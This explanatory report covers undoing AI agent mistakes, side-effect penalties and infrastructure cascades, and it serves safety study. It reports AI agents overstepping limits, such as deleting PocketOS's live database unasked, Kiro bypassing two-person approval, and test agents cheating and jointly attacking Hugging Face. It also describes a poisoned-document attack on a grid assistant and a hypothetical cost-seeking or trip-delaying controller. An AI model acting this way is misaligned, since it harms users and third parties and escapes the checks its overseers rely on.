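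### Adjusting the penalty during use

The right weight depends on the task and on how dangerous the surroundings are, and both can change after deployment. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a weight that adjusts itself. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every action open to the agent. The penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. After each step, λ changes:

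λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + k(ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ is 1 if step t caused a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will accept, and k sets the speed of adjustment. If α and k are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without a violation therefore offset the increase from one violation, so the rate settles near one in ten.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

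α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/k + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default is truly safe and the overseers score every other action differently from it. With α = 0.05, λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and k = 0.1, it guarantees a rate of at most 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000.

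In a text adventure game with moral choices, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target rate of 10%, violations fell to 10.9% and the agent's reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not far above the 35 the agent earned by always taking the safest action. In a separate test on software repairs, weaker overseers also limited how often a stronger agent got deliberate flaws into the code.

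The experiment closest to an ecosystem is a gridworld with eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Overman and Bayati compared their method, which adjusts the weight of the penalty, with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight. Over 70 steps in summer, their method had a lower harm count (61 against 88). In winter its count was higher (55 against 19) because the penalty relaxed and the agent visited 36 squares instead of 19. In longer runs, both methods had violation rates of about 23%, but the adjustable method earned more reward (70 against 62) and its violation rate varied much less from run to run.

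We can learn little about irreversible loss from this gridworld. A step that harms one animal counts as the same violation as a step that harms twenty, so the adjustment of λ ignores the size of the harm, much as unreachability does. New animals also keep appearing as the temperature rises. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes stricter only after a loss has happened and someone has observed it. Limiting violations to one in a hundred is useful when people can repair each one, but if a single violation can destroy a fish stock, the weight rises too late to protect it.

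### What the penalties need to know

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states and simulating the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. A power grid with 100 lines, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ states. Wainwright and Eckersley add that random events make nearly every state unique, so an exact return may be impossible even when nothing important has been lost. Attainable utility preservation needs far less computation because it tracks only a few goals, but it must still predict how each action would affect the system's ability to achieve them.

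A wrong prediction can disable the penalty. In the four-state fishery, the penalty was 0.5 because the program's model predicted that a sparse stock could not recover. If the model wrongly predicts that it can, all four states appear reachable and the penalty is zero, however large its weight.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, tried to learn irreversibility from observation instead. Their network gives each state a number that tends to rise over time. Broken vases do not mend themselves, so breaking one raises the number, and the agent is penalised for the increase. This method does not require simulating a baseline. But the network learns from an agent that acts at random, and Rahaman and colleagues concede that random actions explore complex environments poorly. If a fishery has never collapsed, the network would have no example of a collapse there to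 learn from.

People can also label actions by hand. Kovalenko and Redchych labelled an office tool destructive if a user could not correct its effects later. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. Models trained with these tools learned to ask before using the destructive ones, but they asked much less often with new tools, and adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. Fixed labels also work less well in a fishery than in an office, because a quota increase is easy to correct when fish are plentiful but may be irreversible when they are scarce.

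These methods are therefore most promising where engineers can describe which options an action would remove, as they often can for files or warehouse robots. They are least reliable in grids, markets and ecosystems. Grid components can fail in more combinations than anyone can simulate, the effect of a trade depends on how other traders respond, and biologists may discover a fish stock's threshold for collapse only after the stock has crossed it.

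## What recorded failures of AI agents show about undoing mistakes

Computer files should be the easiest things to restore after a mistake, because a copy is as good as the original. AI agents now delete files, change databases and send payments for their users. Since 2025, enough of their mistakes have become public to show how well people can undo them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

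The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The access token it used came from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

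The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane restored the newest other copy that Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable.

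Press accounts differ on whether all the data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained, as Crane's first post had said. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as later saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Railway's own statement, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the customer got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have made a statement.

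Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had sent its command by an older route that had no such delay, and Railway has since added one. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but were easy to miss.

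As at Kyoto University and UniSuper, recovery depended on a copy that the deletion had not reached. For more than a day, however, the people who had to respond did not know that they could recover the data, and acting as if it were lost caused further problems. When Crane restored the old database, more recent customers were missing from it, although the payment system was still billing them. The later recovery also could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

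Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands unless asked to. The rule it quoted was about Git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it did not strictly cover storage volumes. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation by reading the record of what happened, as anyone else could.

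### Two catalogues of incidents

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Each record needed a working source and a supporting quotation. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those involved harm to a real party. The other 255 were mostly weaknesses that researchers had found or demonstrated before anyone was harmed.

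| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the developer | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Actual harm occurred in 24% of the records in the whole table and 83% of those in the first two rows. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to cause harm. If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations, the 24% would fall to 19% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the records from a single research website raises the 24% to 31%. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of tasks agents have carried out, including the successful ones, and nobody publishes that number.

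Kumar and colleagues also planned to record whether each harm was reversible, but too few sources included this information for it to be usable. One person assigned the labels and a second could see them while checking, so the check does not measure independent agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built a second catalogue using ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents search for reports and compare each one with the most detailed source available. The comparison matters because a person's mistake can appear in headlines as an agent's. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster blamed human error after an investigation.

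The search produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers verified 244 of them and kept the 199 that met two criteria: the agent chose the action that caused the harm, and the researchers could try to reproduce the incident without training a model. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, 62 of them without an attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The catalogue's labels don't record whether anyone recovered the data, so these losses may not all have been permanent.

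ROGUE-AI cannot be used to calculate a failure rate either. Its count of incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but people may also have used agents more, and reporters may have paid them more attention.

### Misalignment or error

Wang and colleagues gave each incident one main cause. The table shows the causes of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use.

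| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or confirmed | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond its task | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 7 |
| Other causes | | 11 |

An agent that goes beyond its task or ignores a rule is better described as misaligned, and 17 of the 72 cases, just under a quarter, fit that description. An agent that deletes the wrong database while trying to do what its user wants has made an error. The 21 cases labelled unchecked authority could be either, because the label describes a missing safeguard and not what the agent was pursuing. If all 21 were also counted as misalignment, the share would be just over half.

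These proportions are rough. When another AI model relabelled the causes of the 72 incidents, its labels matched the originals in only 55. Many incidents also have several causes. The PocketOS agent, for example, had too much authority, acted on the wrong target and did something nobody had requested.

Experiments can separate the causes better than labels can. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline simulations. Most have a control version that removes only the hazard blamed in the original report. One simulation is based on an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The simulated agent has to fix a bug, but the project's tests use the live database, so running them wipes 1,206 records. Five current models wiped the records in about half of their sessions. In the control version, where the tests used a temporary database,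 no session lost any records.

Across all the simulations, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. These are true rates only for situations built around a hazard that an agent had already failed to avoid. How often agents encounter such hazards in real work is unknown.

The researchers then tested whether a warning would reduce harm in simulations where the models usually caused it. A note naming the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would erase the live database, cut harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the user's rule helped much less than the warning. Much of the harm therefore came from agents that had not recognised what their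 action would do, which is closer to error than to misalignment.

The researchers replayed the harmful step from 208 sessions, and in 42 of them the model still caused harm even with a warning immediately before that step. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for 37 of the 42. These sessions resemble the example of a robot that breaks a vase because its objective does not include vases. Penalties for side effects are meant to solve that problem. Alternatively, the models may have failed to connect the warning with the action.

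The clearest case of misalignment in the catalogue happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability. Agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and found that they could communicate with agents in other test environments. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on a shared board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed the attack, which gave the agents access to internal data and login credentials.

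The catalogue partly supports both sides of the argument about learning from use. In 51 simulations, none of the five current models caused harm, but older or weaker models did in 23 of them, so developers seem to have fixed some mistakes. However, differences between the simulated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Blocking the agent's access to the live database may therefore prevent more harm than using a better model.

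### How well recovery tools work

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence that recovery tools work in practice. The study covered 50 systems: 26 coding agents, 12 programs for running agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. It examined eight kinds of recovery tool and counted at most one report of real use for each kind in each system. Of the 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure. The outcome was unclear in the other ten.

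| Recovery tool | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and automatic checks | 39 | 3 |

Several tools worked as designed and still left the user worse off. One person used the undo command in Aider, a coding agent, to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it. A user of Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" when a software installation got stuck, and the agent then deleted their home folders. Logs helped more because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

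The figures make recovery look worse than it is. In 98 of the 128 cases, the evidence came only from issues on GitHub, a site where programmers report problems, and few people write there to say that an undo command worked. Many of the checkpoint reports also concern work sessions that would not restart properly, which is often an inconvenience rather than a permanent loss. AI agents classified the cases, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label against the evidence.

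The study also found that none of the 38 systems in practical use had a tool to compensate for an agent's effects on other people's systems, such as by cancelling a booking when a later step of a trip fails. The bias in reporting cannot explain this finding. Researchers had evaluated such a tool in three prototypes, but Hapuarachchi found no reports of anyone using one in real work.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

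If recovery is this unreliable, an owner might want to know in advance which actions need it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The earlier state can be restored exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
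| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

More than half of the tools that change anything are classed as irreversible. A change can be undone exactly only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion met the first condition but not the second, because only Railway could restore the data.

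Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when other people keep working after an agent's mistake. In one test, an agent edited a text file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits. A program that merged the versions kept the later edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In another test, deleting a database table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state but also erased a row that somebody had since added. An undo can therefore do more harm the longer people build on the mistake.

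The classes need more testing. AI helped to draft them, and Sufi, the only human reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested. Even so, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a class that is harder to reverse. The tests also found exceptions. Undoing a Git commit, which is in class R1, lost the record of an unfinished merge. An unsaved draft in a closed browser tab came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so the right class for closing a tab depends on the browser.

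An owner could use the classes to decide when an agent must ask for permission. In recordings of 1,209 harmless sessions, a rule based on the classes would have interrupted the agents 1,904 times. People who face that many requests have a reason to click "allow always", as the Gemini CLI user did. In ROGUE-AI's simulations, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user approved only what the task required, but one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, then finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard.

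### What rollback cannot reach

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) explain the limits of rollback by distinguishing an agent's memory from the world it acts on. A program can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point because it is only data. The agent's effects on the world are reversible only if some further action cancels them. Zhai and colleagues note that a better planner cannot unsend an email that has arrived. If the user's wishes change and an earlier irreversible action conflicts with the new ones, no algorithm can fully satisfy them.

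Sent messages cannot be rolled back, because the sender can delete a stored copy or send a correction but cannot make recipients forget what they have read. Coding agents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue published internal screenshots under employees' accounts, and taking the screenshots down would not have deleted any copies people had already made. Leaked passwords are easier to deal with because their owner can replace them, which makes the old ones useless.

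Payments are hard to undo because the money belongs to somebody else once the transfer is final. Restoring the sender's records to the previous day would only make them wrong. The sender needs a refund, which depends on the recipient or on an institution that can compel one. The catalogue includes a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. In the simulation, none of the five current models repeated that mistake, but an older, weaker model did.

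Restoring a backup does not reverse a physical action. A fishery program can restore last month's quota in its database, but it can't bring back fish that boats caught under the wrong quota. The Agent Incident Registry holds 44 records of autonomous physical systems that do not use generative AI, and 43 of them involved actual harm. As with the rest of the registry, that proportion depends on which events people report.

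Engineers also cannot restore lost time, even when they can repair everything else. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent and could not stop it. The researchers reviewed 695 incidents and concluded that what people can stop or undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent as well as on the model.

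Zhai and colleagues similarly conclude that owners can reduce these losses only by changing the tools, for example by postponing irreversible steps. Railway does this by delaying deletions for 48 hours, which causes few problems because customers rarely need their data to disappear at once. Delay is a much bigger problem when an action is useful only if it happens immediately, as when a controller has to balance supply and demand on a power grid.

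## Whether an infrastructure failure could become permanent

When an automatic action on a power grid goes wrong, the failure can spread before anyone has time to review it. Whether the harm lasts depends on how much of the grid fails, what equipment breaks, and whether people can still repair and restart the grid.

### How a power failure spreads

Suppose five lines bring power to a city, each carrying 80 units with a capacity of 110. If one line trips (disconnects automatically to protect itself), the other four share its load and carry 100 each. If two trip together, the other three would have to carry 133 each, which is beyond their capacity, so they trip too and the city loses all 400 units. Real lines don't share a load equally, but overloads spread in the same way.

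Grid operators plan for this with the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. The five lines satisfy the rule until one of them trips. After that, a second trip would bring down the other three, which can carry at most 330 units. Operators therefore have to know about the first trip and cut the flow from 400 units to 330 before anything else fails, either by starting generators inside the city or by disconnecting some customers.

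The rule also relies on two simultaneous failures being a rare coincidence. If each line has a one-in-1,000 chance of tripping in a given hour, and the lines fail independently, two or more will trip in the same hour about once in 100,000 hours. But if all five lines use the same controller, and it has a flaw that trips them all at once about once in 10,000 hours, total failure becomes about eleven times as likely, although each line trips only 10% more often. Raising each line's capacity to 140 would let the system survive the loss of any two, but no amount of spare capacity helps when all five disconnect.

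A misaligned controller could also do damage that is harder to notice. If its objective is cheap electricity, it might import more power and load each of the five lines to 95. Bills would fall and every line would stay below its limit, so nobody would notice a problem from the daily results until a line tripped. But the grid could no longer survive the loss of one line, because the other four would each have to carry almost 119, which is above their limit.

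### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations and communications networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, models this kind of dependence using two networks whose nodes are paired one to one. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. When some power nodes fail, their partners in the communications network fail too. This breaks the communications network into pieces, and the smaller pieces stop working. More power nodes then lose their partners, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

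If a random share p of the power nodes survives the initial failure, and each node has k random links on average, the share P still working at the end satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, the results are as follows.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent networks |
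|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes have failed. The interdependent pair collapses abruptly once kp, the average number of links per node multiplied by the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, falls below about 2.46. Near that threshold, a tiny extra loss can turn partial service into none. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which withstand random failures well on their own, become more fragile when they depend on each other.

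Critics object that power does not behave like this, because electricity follows physical laws. Losing a line can overload another one far away while nearby lines keep working. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack argued in 2010 that models based only on which components are connected can be misleading about where a grid is vulnerable. Korkali and colleagues added power flows in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) and allowed operators to use the communications network to contain a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of their model, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable.

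The model also does not include repairs, so a node that fails stays failed. This supports Sienicki and Sienicki's warning against using such models to draw conclusions about recovery.

### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The 2004 final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to northern Ohio. Soon after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working, and the operators did not realise it. When the main server failed at 2:41, a backup server took over automatically. The backup could replace a broken machine, but it also took over the stalled alarm program, and it failed 13 minutes later.

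Over the next hour, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. None was carrying more than its rated load, and one was carrying less than half. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. The operators should have reduced the flow, but they had no alarms and did not act on phone calls from neighbouring companies suggesting something was wrong. Just before 4:06 p.m. another major line tripped, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the region and shut down more than 500 generating units.

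Most people had power again within two days. Some parts of the United States were without it for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The alarm failure was a malfunction. The supplier later found that two processes could try to change the same data at the same moment, which left the program stuck. The Task Force also blamed untrimmed trees, poor understanding of the grid and inadequate tools at the regional coordinator, so the alarm failure was not the only cause of the blackout, though working alarms might have prevented it.

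### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 shows that automatic protection can spread a failure while working as its owners intended. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found in its 2026 final report that mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because voltage was too high. Earlier large blackouts in Europe had mostly involved overloaded lines or a shortage of generation.

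Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but many Spanish wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Operators also switched important voltage-control equipment by hand, which was too slow that day. Spain allowed its main 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, close to the voltages at which plants disconnect.

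Shortly before 12:33 p.m., a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Some of the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Protection systems then disconnected more plants, which raised the voltage again. As supply fell, the grid automatically disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, but lower demand also tends to raise voltage. All of this happened less than half a minute after the transformer disconnected, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

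The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including earlier oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. A separate Spanish government investigation concluded that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted threshold. Neither account involves AI. The case also does not fit the definition of misalignment, at least for plants that disconnected at the permitted threshold, because each relay protected its plant as the owner wanted, and the harm came from the combined effect of hundreds of relay settings.

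### The outages of November 2026

Three large American systems failed in five days in November 2026. The operators' explanations are separate from a popular theory that linked the failures to AI.

Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to their email. Three ordinary conditions combined to expose it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed their traffic, much as a grid shifts load to the remaining lines. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway stopped responding at the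 worst point.

A software change in July had introduced the defect, which ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. A small pilot would probably have missed it too, which is evidence against expecting early use to reveal most faults.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised old equipment at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The FAA's early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router.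 The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites. The agency found no sign of a cyberattack, and it switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other routers of the same make. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, not all because of the stoppage.

The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* explains that the order to stop departures was a precaution. Aircraft can safely stay on the ground while engineers work on a fault, but a power grid has no equivalent safe default.

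JPMorgan Chase's systems failed on 16 November. A bank spokesman blamed a software bug in the bank's own hardware, according to Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. The spokesman said other banks had delays only on transactions involving Chase. Transactions were back to normal that evening, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*.

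#### The claim about hurried patching

None of the three blamed AI. But on 18 November the *Washington Sun*, relying on three sources, reported that bank executives and the National Security Agency had told members of Congress that the week's outages came from attempts to fix vulnerabilities found by AI. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes the report. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) repeats the claim, but its headline is much firmer than this evidence supports.

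The theory is plausible in general because AI finds software flaws quickly and attackers can use the same tools, so companies hurry to install patches. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

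Later findings do not support the theory in the FAA's case. On 30 November L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router, a problem made worse by a recent change from copper wire to optical fibre. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the next day that the cause was a bad installation. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that he was surprised a single device at a remote site could overwhelm the network. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly and monitoring the network poorly, but conceded that the FAA should have supervised the company better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) adds that Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The parties still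 disagree about who was at fault, but all their accounts concern the replacement of old network equipment, not an urgent security patch.

The evidence is more mixed for Microsoft. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports that the defect did come from a fix the company had prepared for the servers that failed. However, that fix had been in use since July, so it fits poorly with the theory that hurried patches caused the November failures. The theory fits Chase best. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an FBI official who traced the bank's failure to software it had released earlier the same day. But banks release software for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the release was a patch for a flaw found by AI.

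Lichtenberg also reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suspected AI because of what an unnamed contact had told him, though he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The AI critic Gary Marcus also suspected AI and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. Neither offered evidence that an AI system had caused any of the failures. Even if the patching theory is right, AI found flaws that people then repaired too fast, which would not be misalignment.

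### How far AI runs power grids

Grid automation is decades old, and most of it follows fixed rules. Relays disconnect lines and generators, and control software adjusts power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady. Machine learning is common in forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Generative AI has been used mainly for paperwork. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, announced a project with Google to speed up applications to connect new power stations. California's grid operator set out the same year to test AI on reports of equipment outages, and neither project gave AI control of switches.

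*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five experimental systems in which language models work on grid tasks. Four can carry out actions as well as give advice. Only one of those four is reported to have any safety check before an action takes effect, and that check is a rehearsal in a sandbox that also uses a language model.

Rafy proposes a guard that simulates each command on a model of the grid and blocks it if the result would overload a line, cut off part of the network, push a generator past its limits or disconnect too many customers. Rafy tested the guard on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines, using commands from a random generator instead of a language model. In the 500 trials that represented an attack, the generator was set to produce a dangerous command 84% of the time. The results therefore measure how well the guard works, not how often a real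 AI agent would issue such commands.

| Protection | Dangerous commands carried out, of 500 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Checking that the command has a valid format | 421 |
| Filtering suspicious text | 210 |
| Simulating the result first | 0 |

The guard got a perfect score because it used the same grid model that defined which commands were dangerous. But it accepted 5.63% of dangerous commands when the demand data were wrong by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed.

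Suppose the guard's model of the five-line grid gives each line a capacity of 110, but hot weather has reduced the real capacity to 88. An agent proposes disconnecting one line for maintenance. The guard calculates that the other four will carry 100 each and releases the command, and all four trip.

Two other limitations matter for the blackouts described above. The simulation leaves out voltage, so this guard could not have detected the problem in Spain. The guard also checks only whether the grid is within its limits after each command, not whether it could then survive another failure, so the controller that loaded every line to 95 would pass. Engineers could add both checks, but a more detailed simulation would take longer than the present one, which runs in less than a millisecond on this small grid.

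*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant only gives advice. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's assistant consults. The assistant recommends a dangerous switching action that looks routine, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the diagnosis. More broadly, the reviewers are concerned that organisations with no physical connection can share a model, a supplier or a source of data. A map of power lines would not show that two distant grids could fail together for this reason.

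The review synthesises other work and does not estimate how likely any of this is. Its scenario starts with an attacker, but an honest mistake in the document would have much the same effect. The review recommends limiting what an AI system is allowed to do and connect to, and keeping human approval and a way to roll back its actions. On a grid, rollback can reconnect a line but cannot restart a power station by itself.

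### Restarting a grid without outside power

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a complete blackout, operators begin with a black start, using the few stations that can start without power from the grid, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a battery or diesel engine. The first station sends power along a line to a larger one, which starts up and supplies some nearby customers. Operators build several of these separate networks, called islands, then match their frequencies and timing and connect them.

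The early stages are slow because a small island is easily destabilized. If operators reconnect too many customers at once, the frequency drops and the generators trip. PJM's restoration manual advises adding no more than about 5% of the running capacity at a time. With 100 megawatts running, that is 5 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes. Demand is also unusually high at first, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off all start together. Microsoft's engineers had a similar problem when waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back.

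After the Iberian blackout, Portugal's transmission grid was running again in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 16. Spain had help from live connections to France and Morocco. South Australia relied even more heavily on its neighbour Victoria after its statewide blackout in September 2016. The Australian Energy Market Operator reported that both of its contracted black-start services failed, and it rebuilt the grid largely with power from Victoria. Equipment that operators almost never use can fail when they need it, but this is much less serious when a neighbouring grid is still working. If a flawed controller had shut down both states' grids, restoration would have been far harder.

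Delay also makes recovery harder, because the batteries that run switches and communications at substations usually last hours, not days. Once they are empty, crews have to visit each site. Staff also need to be able to work without their usual software. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine and damaged the equipment that the utilities used for remote control. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, although the control systems took months to repair. A utility whose staff no longer knew how to operate substations by hand would have taken longer.

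### Replacing what breaks

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 ended quickly mainly because little equipment was damaged. Relays disconnected equipment early, which spread the outages but saved the generators and transformers that operators then used to restore power.

Control software can cause physical damage if it defeats this protection. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-tonne diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid. A controller with a badly specified objective could cause similar damage unintentionally. For example, if it were rewarded for keeping customers connected, it might learn to delay protective trips, which would score well on most days but burn out a transformer during a serious fault. No blackout is known to have happened this way, and utilities can prevent it by giving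 relays separate hardware that the controller cannot override.

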